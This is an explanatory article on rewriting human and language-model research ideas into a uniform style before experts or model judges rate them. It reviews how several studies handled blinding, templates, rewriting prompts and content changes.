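# Rewriting research texts into a uniform style before expert rating

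## Why research texts are rewritten before experts rate them

Style normalisation means rewriting every text in a study into one style and format while trying to keep the content unchanged. Researchers use it when they ask experts to compare research ideas or papers from human researchers with those from language models (the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude). A person or a language model rewrites the texts after their authors have finished and before any rater sees them. Each group of texts being compared is called an arm. In the simplest design, the human ideas are one arm and the model ideas are the other.

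An expert who scores a research idea sees only a write-up, often a page or two long. Her score reflects the merit of the idea, the quality of the writing and any guess she makes about who wrote it. Suppose a doctoral student and a language model both propose that a model should check its answers by working the same problem in a second language. The student describes this in six informal lines, while the language model produces headed paragraphs, a worked example and a capitalised name for the method. If a reviewer gives the longer version two more points for novelty, the difference is a presentation effect, the part of a score that changes with the writing even when the research stays the same.

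Studies of human and model ideas do not normally have the same idea in both arms, so nobody can read the presentation effect off the scores. The researchers see only a difference between averages, which is roughly

*gap in mean scores = gap in research merit + gap in presentation effects + chance.*

Writing is therefore a confounder, a factor that differs between the groups being compared and also affects the score, so its effect looks like the effect of the thing under study. Recruiting more reviewers reduces random error but does not remove this bias. Raters may take clear and detailed prose for better thinking. They may also recognize the source from the prose, and their opinion of that source may then affect the score.

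### Why hiding the names does not hide the source

Organisers usually blind raters to guard against prejudice about a text's source. They hide which arm of the study each text belongs to, typically by removing names and affiliations.

There is evidence that beliefs about who wrote a text can change how people judge it. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) paired 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles, with GPT-4's own versions. The study asked 556 people to pick the passage in each pair that better matched the target style. People who saw no labels chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. The share was 47.8% among those who saw correct labels and 61.5% among those who saw swapped labels, which credited GPT-4's text to Queneau. All groups saw the same passages, so the 13.7-point difference between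 the two labelled groups comes from the labels.

Two other labelling experiments, neither of which used research texts, disagree about how much labels affect readers. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), readers of everyday texts slightly preferred the model's version when neither text was labelled, but shifted towards whichever text was labelled "Human Generated", even when the label was false. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers of short fiction gave average ratings of 4.72 under a human label, 4.52 under an AI label and 4.37 with no label, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

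Whether the effect carries over to research probably depends on how easily raters can check what they are rating. Haverals and Martin cite work in social psychology on how people use the source as a shortcut when the content is complex or ambiguous. One of their own exercises fits that account. It bans the letter "e", a rule that any reader can check and that GPT-4 broke nine times. The false human label didn't help GPT-4's version, which 6 of 33 people chose, compared with 12 of 31 who saw the correct label. These numbers are very small, but the novelty of an untested idea is much harder to verify than a missing letter, and that seems reason enough to guard against the effect in studies of research ideas.

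Readers can often tell from the prose whether a person or a model wrote a text, even when the names have been removed. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid readers to judge 300 unsigned non-fiction articles, half of them written by models. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only 1 of the 300. These five relied on words that models overuse ("crucial", "testament") and on formulaic sentences and structure. Their majority vote made no mistakes on a batch in which the model articles had been paraphrased an extra time. People who seldom or never used such models for writing did little better than chance. Machine learning reviewers are presumably more like the frequent users, but the articles came from newspapers and magazines, and Russell and colleagues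 make no claim about scientific papers.

Studies of research texts have found the same problem. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven reviewers 192 documents without telling them the source. Half were papers from 2026 and half were proposals by language models. Reviewers judged the text to be AI-generated in 86% of the reviews of model proposals and 39% of the reviews of human papers. Raters who aren't told the source evidently still form a belief about it, and that belief can distort a score just as easily when it is wrong.

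In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) removed the names from 32 one-page proposals, 8 by researchers and 24 by models. The proposals all had the same layout and the same fixed list of sections, and ChatGPT corrected the grammar and typos in the human ones with minimal changes. Four human reviewers still identified 79% of the model proposals and 72% of the human ones, with individual accuracy ranging from 59% to 88%. They took tidy five-step plans, round-number timelines and missing citations as signs of a model, and self-citations, the word "we" and field slang such as "donuts" as signs of a person.

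These reviewers do not seem to have scored proposals differently because of their source. Their average score was 3.52 out of 5 for the human proposals and 3.51 for the model proposals, so a failure of blinding does not by itself prove that the scores are biased. But the two LLM judges in the same study (language models standing in for human raters) both identified the source of all 32 proposals correctly, and both scored the model-written ones about a point higher. In the Queneau experiment, however, where Haverals and Martin also tested 13 language models as judges, the models chose GPT-4's text only 29.8% of the time under correct labels and 64.1% of the time under false ones. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a preference for a certain style and a prejudice about its source can push judgments in opposite directions. If so, removing the labels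 without changing the style could make a comparison more lopsided.

### The 2024 study of research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) made style normalisation known in this field. The three Stanford University researchers wanted to know whether a language model could produce ideas as good as those of working experts. They divided the evaluation of an idea into three components (the idea itself, its write-up, and the experts' evaluation of that write-up) and looked for confounders in each.

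Si and colleagues' main worry about the ideas was that a model left to itself might drift towards safe topics that reviewers find dull, and the study would then measure taste in topics. They therefore limited everyone to prompting, the study of how to instruct a language model so that it performs better, and to seven topics within it: bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, each of whom chose a topic and wrote one idea within ten days, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. Each human idea was matched with a model idea on the same topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted 4,000 short candidates per topic, and the system discarded near-duplicates and ranked the remaining 5% or so. The study then compared three groups of 49 ideas: the human ideas, the model ideas ranked highest automatically, and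 model ideas picked by hand by the paper's first author. The two model groups had 17 ideas in common.

The human writers and the model received the same instructions, example and template for their write-ups. The template had fields for the title, problem statement, motivation, proposed method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. Such a template determines what kinds of information appear, but it does much less to control the style of the sentences or the length of each section (the human ideas averaged 902 words and the automatically ranked model ideas 1,186). Si and colleagues were concerned that human writers might signal quality through extra examples and implementation details, or might write in a more engaging and informal tone. They therefore had a language model rewrite all the ideas into one writing and formatting style, using a prompt that the paper prints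 in full. In a small test, expert judges were 50% accurate at telling the rewritten human ideas from the rewritten model ideas. The first author also checked every human proposal for lost content.

Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews. Each reviewer rated two to seven ideas, including at least one from a human and one from a model, and each idea had two to four reviewers. Twenty-four of the reviewers had also written ideas, but none reviewed their own. Reviewers gave each idea five scores from 1 to 10, with written reasons.

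| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas | Model ideas | Model ideas picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The novelty result is the most robust. It was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review separately, averaged the reviews of each idea, or compared the scores that the same reviewer gave to different arms. The hand-picked ideas' advantage in overall score was significant when each review was counted separately but fell just short when reviews were averaged by idea (p = 0.06). Differences in feasibility were not significant on any test. The three arms have 119, 109 and 109 reviews, which add up to more than the total of 298, probably because reviews of the 17 shared ideas count in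 both model arms.

The 0.80-point gap in novelty is large enough to matter, but a presentation effect of half a point in the models' favour would account for more than half of it. Such an effect would be small compared with the variation between single reviews, which had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points within an arm. The reviewers also agreed only weakly with one another. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves and checked whether both halves put the same ideas in the top and bottom quarters. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% by chance and 71.9% for submissions on language models to a major machine learning conference in 2024. Low agreement is evidence of noise and does not show bias in either direction, but it means that the merits of an idea on paper only loosely determined its scores, which leaves room for the writing to influence them.

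Rewriting could not remove some differences between the human and model arms. Of the 49 human writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their submission at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study may therefore have compared ordinary ideas from good researchers with the best of several thousand drafts from a model.

These results are now out of date as a comparison of people and machines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and several generations of models have followed it. When researchers later carried out ideas from both sides for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the scores of the model ideas also fell further than those of the human ideas. Researchers still rewrite ideas before rating them, however. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), for instance, converts every idea into a document with a title, a motivation of 259 to 330 words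 and a method of 449 to 866 words before judging begins. It also requires equations in every method section, each with an explanation, so that ideas written in vague prose and ideas written in precise formalism are judged on equal terms. That requirement goes somewhat beyond style, since the rewrite must add equations to any idea that had none.

Anyone who uses such a rewrite, or relies on a study that did, needs to know what the rewrite removed, what content it changed, and whether it changed the scores.

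Researchers can test what a rewrite removed by asking raters for a source guess, a judgment of whether each text came from a human or a model. If raters guess correctly more often than chance, this suggests a remaining cue, a feature that survives the rewrite and still differs between the human and model texts, such as length or invented method names. A content audit checks for changes in content by comparing each rewritten text with its original and looking for claims that the rewriter added, lost or altered. If the rewriter fills in missing details in a vague experiment plan, it improves the idea, and reviewers will credit the original author for the improvement. The effect on scores needs a separate test, because raters who cannot identify the source may still give the smoother text a higher score. The 2024 reviews cannot provide that test because the experts read only the rewritten proposals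 and did not score the originals.

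## Choosing how much to rewrite

Before raters see a text, a research team can change almost nothing or replace nearly every word. The lightest treatment removes names, and the heaviest reduces the text to a few sentences or the entries of a form. Heavier treatments generally hide more about the source and risk losing or changing more of the content. This order is only approximate, and a template that someone fills in for the author can change an idea more than a grammar correction does.

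| Treatment | What it hides | What it leaves | Content at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | Names of people, institutions and systems | Wording, layout, length | Very little, apart from links to the author's earlier work |
| Cleaning the format | Bullets, bold type, stray markup | Wording, length, invented names | The order of steps, if numbered lists disappear |
| Common template | Choice and order of sections | Sentence style, length of each section | Points that fit no section; invented text in empty ones |
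| Grammar pass | Errors and unidiomatic phrasing | Tone, structure, level of detail | Technical terms that look like mistakes |
| Full model rewrite | Vocabulary, tone, sentence habits | Topic, type of plan, much of the detail | Caveats, exact conditions, gaps that the rewriter fills |
| Short summary or fixed fields | Nearly all the prose and most of the length | Topic and central mechanism | Implementation, reasons, evidence |

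### What each treatment does in practice

Some studies change the texts only lightly. In *FlowPIE* (2026), which presents a system that develops research ideas from the literature, three doctoral students in computer science scored anonymised ideas in random order. Anonymising stops raters from favouring a system by name, but it leaves the prose unchanged, and Zhong and colleagues found that raters who see no label still form beliefs about the source.

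Cleaning the format removes visible habits such as heavy use of bullets, but it doesn't change the prose. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *More Than Can Be Said*, cleaned, shuffled and anonymised 26 proposals on cancer prognosis before two professors scored them. Some came from Yu and Qiu's own system and the rest from a language model with an ordinary prompt. The professors agreed well with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but this could partly reflect a shared reaction to the prose rather than agreement about the ideas. Cleaning also leaves invented names in place. For example, in a proposal on another topic that Yu and Qiu print, the prompted model named its method "EVN-Compress", after three initials in the prompt.

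A common template fixes which sections each text has. *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (Dong, Li and Lin, 2026) compared seven systems for generating ideas and required all of them to write to one schema. Twelve reviewers then scored the proposals, with the systems' names removed and the order randomised. The systems filled in the template themselves, so a thin evaluation section was a weakness in the system's own output. But when a study imposes the template afterwards, whoever converts the text may find nothing to put under "Evaluation", and must then either leave a visible gap or make something up. A standard phrase such as "not specified in the original" is probably the best solution, though it may lower the idea's score.

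Correcting grammar is rarely enough to hide the source when some texts are written by humans and others by a model. In the physics and cosmology study described earlier, Liu and colleagues lightly corrected the human proposals and used a common layout, but reviewers still identified most of the sources. A full model rewrite, like the one in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, also changes the vocabulary and tone, but it gives the model a chance to improve the idea in every sentence.

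In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) rewrote proposals in a uniform style and also shortened them drastically. They compared two ways of getting ideas from language models: telling the model very little about the task, and asking it to look for analogies in the literature. Five PhD-level researchers each rated 30 proposals from 1 to 5 for how hard it would have been to foresee that the method would work. The raters saw only the task's name, a summary of the paper behind the proposal and a summary of the proposed method. Claude Opus 5 wrote both summaries in one style to reduce cues about which approach had produced the proposal. The whole proposal on the sample form takes a few lines and adapts a financial model of volatility across many assets to forecast the activity of neurons in a zebrafish brain.

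Proposals from the low-information method averaged 3.64, against 2.97 for the analogies. Xu and colleagues don't describe checking the summaries against the full proposals, so part of the difference could come from what the rewriting added or lost. Short summaries still suited this rating, because the raters didn't need implementation details to decide whether a proposal worked. Xu and colleagues had already run the code for all 150 proposals, and each had beaten the best baseline on its task.

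In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reduce each idea to four fields: main target, core breakthrough, innovative methods and experimental design. They worry that LLM judges tend to favour ideas described in more detail and may overlook concise ones of greater value. The sample output in their prompt gives an entire method as "Uncertainty-guided representation learning; Domain-adaptive regularization; Robust contrastive pretraining". Those phrases are not enough to implement the method, and a reader can't tell whether the original explained how to estimate uncertainty or only mentioned it. Yet in the prompt for the first round of scoring, they warn the judge that an idea may look compelling but lack supporting details, so the judge may mark an idea down for lacking details that the conversion removed.

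*LigBench* compares new ideas with ideas that a model extracts from more than 11,000 conference papers, and the instructions for the two also differ. The experimental design for a new idea can include evaluation metrics, but the model is told to ignore results, numbers and metrics in a paper. Heavy rewriting can thus create a difference between the groups that wasn't in the original texts.

Four fields seem to preserve a good deal of information. When GPT-5 was given only the fields for 269 pairs of similar papers, it picked the paper with the higher review rating 82% of the time. GPT-4o did so 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. GPT-5's result is hard to interpret because the papers and their reviews were public, and some may have been in its training data.

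### A test for separating style from content

Whoever designs the study has to decide what the rewriter may change. One test is to imagine giving the original and the rewrite to a competent researcher who has to carry out the project. If she would do the same work from either version, they differ only in style. They differ in content if one would lead her to a different experiment or leave her to decide something the other specifies.

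People can make judgments of this kind, but they don't always agree. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) measured how LLM judges respond to restyled ideas. For that study, people compared 320 pairs of originals and variants to check that the variants kept the scientific content, and they needed a procedure for settling disagreements.

**Length and detail.** A word count can't show whether extra words add a step, which is content, or only repeat a point, which is style. Dong and colleagues left this judgment to their reviewers, telling them not to reward a longer proposal unless the additional detail improved its scientific content. In one of their cases, a fluent draft proposed to model interactions between parasites and their hosts and to run some generic robustness tests. The final proposal modelled each stage of the parasite's life cycle and added a test on host species that the model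 had not seen. A researcher following the final proposal would build something different, so a rewrite that made the two versions look alike would erase a real advantage.

Studies also disagree about how detail should affect scores. Wang and colleagues treat a more detailed description as a source of bias, while raters for *IdeaAnchor* (2026) compared proposals on "methodological specificity", meaning which one offered the more concrete and actionable plan with specific technical details. A study that uses this criterion can't reduce every method to a phrase when rewriting the proposals.

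**Invented names.** The rewriter can replace "EVN-Compress" with "the proposed method" without affecting the person doing the work, if the description of the method is complete. Sometimes the name is part of the description. For example, *ResearchStudio-Idea* includes a sample idea titled "Phase-Stratified Credit", which indicates that the method assigns credit separately to each phase of a model's reasoning. The rewriter should make sure the text explains this before deleting the name. Names of existing methods are content and have to stay.

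**Citations.** Applied literally, the test would allow citations to be removed, because a researcher could run the same experiment without them. But a reference to a paper that tried the experiment three years ago matters a great deal to anyone scoring novelty, and it might lead the researcher not to start. The test therefore has to cover the decision to begin a project as well as the work itself. Citations can also reveal the source, since reviewers in the physics study took missing ones as a sign of a model. Deleting all citations would remove that cue, but it would also hide invented references, which are a real defect. Keeping the citations and putting them into one format seems better, though some cue would remain.

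A rewriter can put unsupported enthusiasm and routine hedging into the same neutral tone while keeping every caveat that comes with a reason. Whether an author writes that a method "will" or "may" improve accuracy seldom changes the experiment. But a researcher who reads "This may fail on short documents, which give the model little context" knows what to try first.

The answer also depends on who the imagined researcher is. A specialist will fill in the usual training settings without noticing that they are missing, while a newcomer may get stuck. Choosing the imagined researcher in advance, such as someone who has published on the topic, at least makes the decisions consistent across arms.

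### Equations and undecided points in ResearchStudio-Idea

Equations and admissions of unresolved choices are harder to classify, and *ResearchStudio-Idea* had to decide how to handle both. The paper describes a set of tools, mainly IdeaSpark, for generating research ideas with language models. The developers compared IdeaSpark with three other sources: Claude Opus 4.8, the model underlying IdeaSpark, with generic instructions for generating ideas; Opus 4.8 with a single prompt; and GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. Each source produced one idea for each of 100 problems, which the developers derived from the titles of papers chosen for oral presentation at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference.

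The three-section format allowed 259 to 330 words for the motivation and 449 to 866 for the method. The developers took these ranges from the conference papers that supplied the problems. The limits narrow the differences in length, but one method section could still be almost twice as long as another, and the longest permitted document (1,196 words without the title) is about 69% longer than the shortest (708). The developers do not say who or what converted the ideas, and they do not describe comparing the converted ideas with the originals.

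The judges were language models. One ranked the four ideas for each problem by quality without knowing their sources, and another searched the literature for overlapping work to score novelty. Both repeated this three times with new labels. No person rated the ideas, so this study can't show whether the developers' format is sensible for human raters, though it may well be. The developers describe a blind study with experts as their next step.

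The developers required equations so that judges would score a text's substance rather than how technical it looked, and conference papers in this field usually contain equations anyway. Whether the requirement adds content depends on how much the original text had already worked out.

Suppose an idea proposes to let a model attempt each question several times and then to "strengthen the attempts that score better than the others". A rewriter who needs an equation could write either of these:

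*weight = reward − group average*

*weight = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation*

The second equation is the standard formula that appears in IdeaSpark's sample idea. If four attempts at one question earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and four attempts at another earn 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.5 for both questions. Under the first equation, the better attempts get a weight of 0.5 on the first question and 0.1 on the second, so the first question influences training five times as strongly. Under the second equation, they get a weight of 1 on both. These are different training methods, and the writer of the original sentence had not chosen between them. If she had written "subtract the group average and divide by the standard deviation", replacing her words with the second equation would only have changed the notation.

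So the requirement adds content to some ideas, probably most to the vaguest. The developers report no comparison with and without equations, so the effect on the scores is unknown. Their quality judge gave the depth of the method a large weight, which could reward precision that the conversion had added. But GPT-5.5 came last on quality for all 100 problems despite the format, and the developers describe its ideas as a near-identical template that ignored the topic. A more cautious rule would put existing equations into one notation and add a new equation only where the original wording already determines it.

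When IdeaSpark cannot supply an important detail without guessing, it marks the detail as a decision for the author. None of the other three sources produced such flags. The developers removed the flags before judging, arguing that they are notes to the author, not part of the idea, and that leaving them in would penalize IdeaSpark for being open about what is undecided.

The developers support this with a pilot in section 14.7 of the paper. On five problems, IdeaSpark ranked roughly one place lower with the flags left in, which put it behind Opus 4.8 with a single prompt. Removing the flags restored its lead. In the main comparison, where first place earned 4 points and last place 1, IdeaSpark averaged 3.87 and the runner-up 2.57. One place is worth one point, so the flags' effect could be almost as large as IdeaSpark's 1.3-point lead. But five problems are very few, and the developers give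 no further figures for the pilot.

The pilot shows that the flags affected the ranking, but not that the judges were wrong to respond to them. Someone carrying out the research would want to know that an important step is still undecided, so by the test above the flags are content. The developers also treat an honest gap as more valuable than "fluent filler" when they explain how IdeaSpark works. Their worry about fairness is still reasonable, because the other ideas may have had just as many gaps that their authors didn't disclose. Removing the flags from one arm hides what its author disclosed, but leaving them in penalizes that author for disclosing it. It would be better to ask every author, human or model, to list the undecided points when writing the idea. The rewriter should not add that list afterwards, because finding gaps in a plan is itself a contribution to the research.

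### Whether clear writing should count

Some researchers would object to removing differences in writing at all, because they see clear writing as evidence of clear thinking. An author who can't explain what a method does may not have worked it out, and rewriting a muddled plan clearly would hide a problem that reviewers should notice. Reviewers routinely treat clarity as evidence, and many rating forms ask about it.

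The opposing view is that a comparison of ideas should not reward prose. Language models write fluently even when there is no real idea behind the text, as in the first draft of the parasite example. A good idea may also be badly written because its author was in a hurry or writing in a second language. If another team will carry out the project, the author's wording will soon stop mattering.

Both sides can be right that clear writing goes with good thinking and still disagree about whether reviewers should use clarity to judge merit. Suppose that among human proposals, one additional point of clarity goes with half a point of additional merit. A reviewer who relies on this will judge human proposals reasonably well. If she also relies on it for model proposals that are one point clearer only because models write smoothly, she will overrate them by half a point. Clarity can therefore be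 good evidence of merit within each arm and still bias the comparison between them.

Part of the dispute arises because "clarity" can mean either a definite plan or readable sentences. Dong and colleagues asked reviewers to score clarity as its own criterion, defined as "coherent, specific, and easy to understand". Their system beat its strongest competitor by 0.46 points out of 5 on clarity and by 0.51 on overall quality, while its lead of 0.10 on novelty could easily be due to chance. We can't tell from these scores which kind of clarity the reviewers liked. The test above counts a definite plan as content and readable sentences as style, so a rewrite that makes the sentences equally readable but leaves a vague plan vague would keep most of the evidence that the first camp cares about.

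How much to rewrite depends largely on what the ratings are for. An organisation picking ideas for its own staff to carry out has little reason to reward the author's prose. For a funder, the original text is relevant evidence, because the applicant will do the work and will have to explain it to others. The original is also the right text to rate when the goal is to predict how a conference will receive a paper, since conference reviewers will read it as written. A narrow technical question may need hardly any text. To find out whether two proposals relied on the same mechanism, Xu and colleagues showed raters one sentence for each.

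### Full papers and one-page ideas

Raters of a one-page idea have only the description to judge and must imagine the results, so the prose probably influences them more than it would in a paper, where they can look at the experiments. A single page is also short enough for someone to compare the rewritten version with the original line by line. A full rewrite by a model is therefore more useful for one-page ideas than for papers, and easier to check.

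A full paper contains hundreds of claims, many with numbers and conditions attached, and a rewriter can damage any of them. What counts as content also changes, because the work is already done and the relevant reader now wants to reproduce the result or rely on it. That reader needs to know whether a method "improves accuracy" or "improves accuracy on two of five datasets", and how strong each conclusion is, so both count as content. These are reasons to edit papers more lightly, such as by removing identifiers and standardising the layout, unless there is evidence that the remaining differences in style affect the scores.

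Writing still matters when reviewers assess finished work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, reviewers scored ideas after researchers had carried them out, and had a week for each review. They could answer one question, whether the method outperformed established baselines, from the results. But the lowest grade on one of the scales covers work whose contributions the reviewer "cannot identify", and a badly written report of a sound project could receive that grade. This is fair if the purpose is to judge the report as a publication, but may not be if the purpose is to judge the idea.

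Comparing finished papers with untested proposals is harder still. Somebody has to cut the papers down to proposal form, as Wang and colleagues do by leaving out the results. The shortened paper still has an advantage that restyling cannot remove, because it describes the version of the method its authors settled on after running the experiments.

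## Writing the rewriting instructions

In practice, the prompt given to the model that rewrites research ideas determines what the study treats as style. The 2024 study's prompt is a useful first example because some of its instructions violate its own rule against changing content.

### The prompt from the 2024 study

Si and colleagues tell the model in their prompt that it is a writing assistant, and give it "a student's research idea" and a template idea to imitate. They use the same description for every idea, so the prompt does not reveal which ideas came from a language model. With that information, the rewriter might handle the two arms differently.

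The prompt's main rule is to "only edit the wording and formatting", and it gives punctuation, capitalisation, line breaks and bullet points as examples. The rewriter should also replace informal phrases with vocabulary like the template's. An example probably conveys a style more precisely than an adjective such as "academic", but it also contains things that aren't style. The template idea is presumably the worked example from the writing instructions, which summarises Chain-of-Verification, a published method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in the draft, answers them separately and then revises. The example gives the method a name, an abbreviation and four titled steps. A rewriter could easily mistake these for part of the style and give a plain human idea a name and four steps.

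Most of the layout instructions carry little risk. The title has no number, the other six sections are numbered 1 to 6, and blank lines appear only between sections. Another instruction removes stray line-break codes, which a program's output may contain but a person's document normally won't. In the method section, the rewriter should "avoid any big changes", so paragraphs stay paragraphs and bullets stay bullets. This protects the section where a careless edit would do the most damage, but if one arm tends to write its methods as lists, reviewers will still see the lists.

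The prompt then gives a long list of prohibitions. The rewriter must "preserve the exact meaning", drop no sections, and keep every clarification and example in brackets and every mention of a data source. It must not rename any model, dataset or method. The prompt gives the instruction about examples twice and ends the one about data sources with an exclamation mark, which suggests that such details had disappeared in earlier drafts. A model told only to keep the meaning may drop a bracketed example as redundant, so it helps to name what must stay.

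The reviews suggest that these prohibitions worked at least some of the time. The first failing that Si and colleagues list for the model ideas is vagueness about implementation, and one reviewer complained that it was unclear how to compute the weighted sum in a step called "Constellation Formation". The rewriter evidently did not fill that gap. It also kept the invented name, as the prompt required.

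### Three clauses that change content

The prompt tells the rewriter to keep citations that name an author, remove those that are only a number, and reword the sentence so it still reads smoothly. It removes the numbers because the template has no section for references, so they may not refer to anything. But if the author did attach a reference list, "unlike reference 3, we do not retrain the model" becomes "unlike earlier work, we do not retrain the model", and the reviewer no longer knows which paper to look up.

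This matters most for novelty. On the review form, reviewers had to compare each idea with everything that had appeared online before July 2024 and name similar work if they gave a low score. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to explain why a method was not new. Without the citation, a reviewer may miss the closest paper and score the idea too high, or conclude that the author doesn't know the literature and score it too low. The clause also affects only authors who cite by number, who may be more common in one arm than the other.

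The second clause concerns the fallback plan, the plan for what to do if the method fails. If the plan is a list of bullets, the rewriter should "condense them into one coherent paragraph". This makes it look like the fallback plan in the worked example, which is a single paragraph of two sentences. Condensing can also remove content, because a rewriter given six alternatives, each with its own analysis, has to choose what to leave out.

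That choice could affect the feasibility score. A score of 5 describes a project that would need careful planning and "some modifications to the original proposal", while a 6 needs only reasonable planning. Seeing a concrete second plan may make a reviewer more willing to give the 6. A long list of things that might go wrong could have the opposite effect by making the project look fragile. Asking for one paragraph that keeps every alternative would give the same layout without this risk.

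In the third clause, Si and colleagues tell the rewriter to change any version of Claude to Claude-3.5 and any version of LLaMA, Meta's family of openly available models, to LLaMA-3. Other models stay as they are. They don't explain the clause, but old version numbers can make a plan look dated, and a language model may well name older systems because they appear in its training data. The worked example includes LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, so writers in both arms saw outdated models.

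This is a change of content by the test in the previous section, because the person carrying out the project would run a different model. It is probably harmless in most proposals. But suppose a plan compares Claude 2 with Claude 3 to see whether an effect grows as models improve. The rewritten plan would compare Claude-3.5 with itself, and a reviewer could fairly give it one of the form's low feasibility scores for flawed experiments. The update can also lower a proposal's expected effectiveness, because every proposal had to include an example on which the existing method fails, and a newer model may get that example right.

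The amount of computing a plan appears to need can change too. Reviewers were told to assume plenty of access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but few graphics processors. A plan built around a small LLaMA-2 model becomes harder to judge if the rewrite says only "LLaMA-3", without the model's size. Someone checking the rewrites for lost content, as the paper's first author did, may not flag any of these changes, because the prompt asked for them. It is better to tell all authors which models are available before they start writing than to correct the plans afterwards.

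### A prompt for short ideas in plain language

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, used a much more aggressive rewrite. They compared human and AI teams' solutions to six general problems, not research ideas. The problems included plastic waste, staff turnover and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Human teams of three or six people, recruited mainly through university mailing lists, had up to 12 minutes to agree on a solution to each problem they were given. The AI teams had three or six language-model agents, which in most conditions discussed and revised their ideas. Five trained judges, rather than subject experts, rated 341 human solutions and 4,541 AI solutions for novelty and usefulness.

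GPT-4.1 paraphrased every solution before the judges saw it. Hu and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0. At that setting it picks the most likely word each time, so repeated runs give nearly the same text. The researchers instructed the model to write in the third person and in everyday words, to use the active voice where possible, and to stay under 100 words.

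That limit is only a maximum. GPT-4.1 had to shorten long solutions but keep brief ones at about their original length, so a hurried team's 40 words would stay at about 40, while 300 words from a model team would shrink to just under 100. *ResearchStudio-Idea* set minimum lengths as well.

Hu and colleagues refined the prompt in pilot tests, and several clauses seem written to address particular habits of the model teams. If a text proposes to "evolve" one thing into another, the rewriter should describe only the second thing. If a text has a header such as "Final Idea", the rewriter should ignore everything outside that section. The rewriter should also remove branded terms, metaphorical names in quotation marks, and leftovers from brainstorming. If a text lists many technical components, the rewriter should focus on the main mechanism and main benefits.

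The last of these changes content by design, since the judges may see only four of a solution's eight components. The "evolve" clause can also change content. If a team wants to evolve public libraries into repair workshops, a paraphrase that mentions only repair workshops omits that the buildings and staff already exist, which is much of what makes the idea practical.

The two prompts give opposite instructions about invented names, and each suits its own texts. A solution to plastic waste seldom depends on its brand name, so removing it loses little. In a research proposal, the method's name may recur in the experiment plan and the test cases, so removing it in only some places would confuse the reader. A model may also mistake a published method's name for one the author invented. A rule against changing any name avoids both mistakes but leaves the names as a cue to the text's source.

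Even an explicit instruction to remove names does not always work. Hu and colleagues print the 30 top-scoring solutions, five for each problem, as the judges read them. All came from language models, and at least three still have brand-like names: "Reality Reboot Pods", "AquaVerse Odyssey" and the "Adaptive Immune Supply Chain Matrix".

The pilots were meant to reduce cues while preserving each idea's "substantive mechanism". But neither the prompt appendix nor the method description reports comparing the finished paraphrases with the originals. This is a significant gap because the rewrite deliberately simplifies and shortens the text.

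The model teams' solutions scored much higher for creativity than the human teams'. Hu and colleagues rescaled the judges' ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a creativity score, which averaged 0.297 for the model teams and 0.151 for the human teams. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, was 1.50. Nearly all of the advantage came from novelty (d = 1.29), while usefulness was about equal (d = 0.08).

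The paraphrasing is unlikely to explain a gap that large. In the 2024 study, the automatically ranked model ideas had a novelty advantage of about d = 0.57, calculated from the averages per idea, which is less than half as large. The model teams in Hu and colleagues' study also did better on all six problems. Still, 1.50 is not a precise measurement of the difference in ideas. The paraphrases may have made complicated solutions sound simpler than they were, and the judges had no technical details to check them against. One of the top-scoring ideas is an edible strip for the roof of the mouth, with tiny sensors that recognise the start of the word "sorry" and close to block the breath. A reader of the paraphrase can't tell whether the original explained how that would work.

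### Choosing the rewriter

If the rewriter also wrote some of the texts, it may leave its own prose almost untouched, or interpret its own ideas more accurately than other people's. GPT-4.1 both wrote and rewrote texts in Hu and colleagues' study. It took part in all 71 experimental conditions, while the other models took part in 26. By subtraction, it wrote about 2,100 of the 4,541 team solutions.

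There is no obvious sign that rewriting its own work helped GPT-4.1. Where all the models worked under the same conditions, its teams usually scored below those using o3, an OpenAI model built for longer reasoning. In one kind of structured discussion, for example, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.277 and o3 on its high setting averaged 0.345. Mixed teams of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 averaged between 0.28 and 0.31, about twice the human score, so the AI teams' lead over humans doesn't depend on GPT-4.1 rewriting its own work. But this evidence is limited, because o3 may have produced better ideas, and GPT-4.1 might treat any model's prose more gently than a person's.

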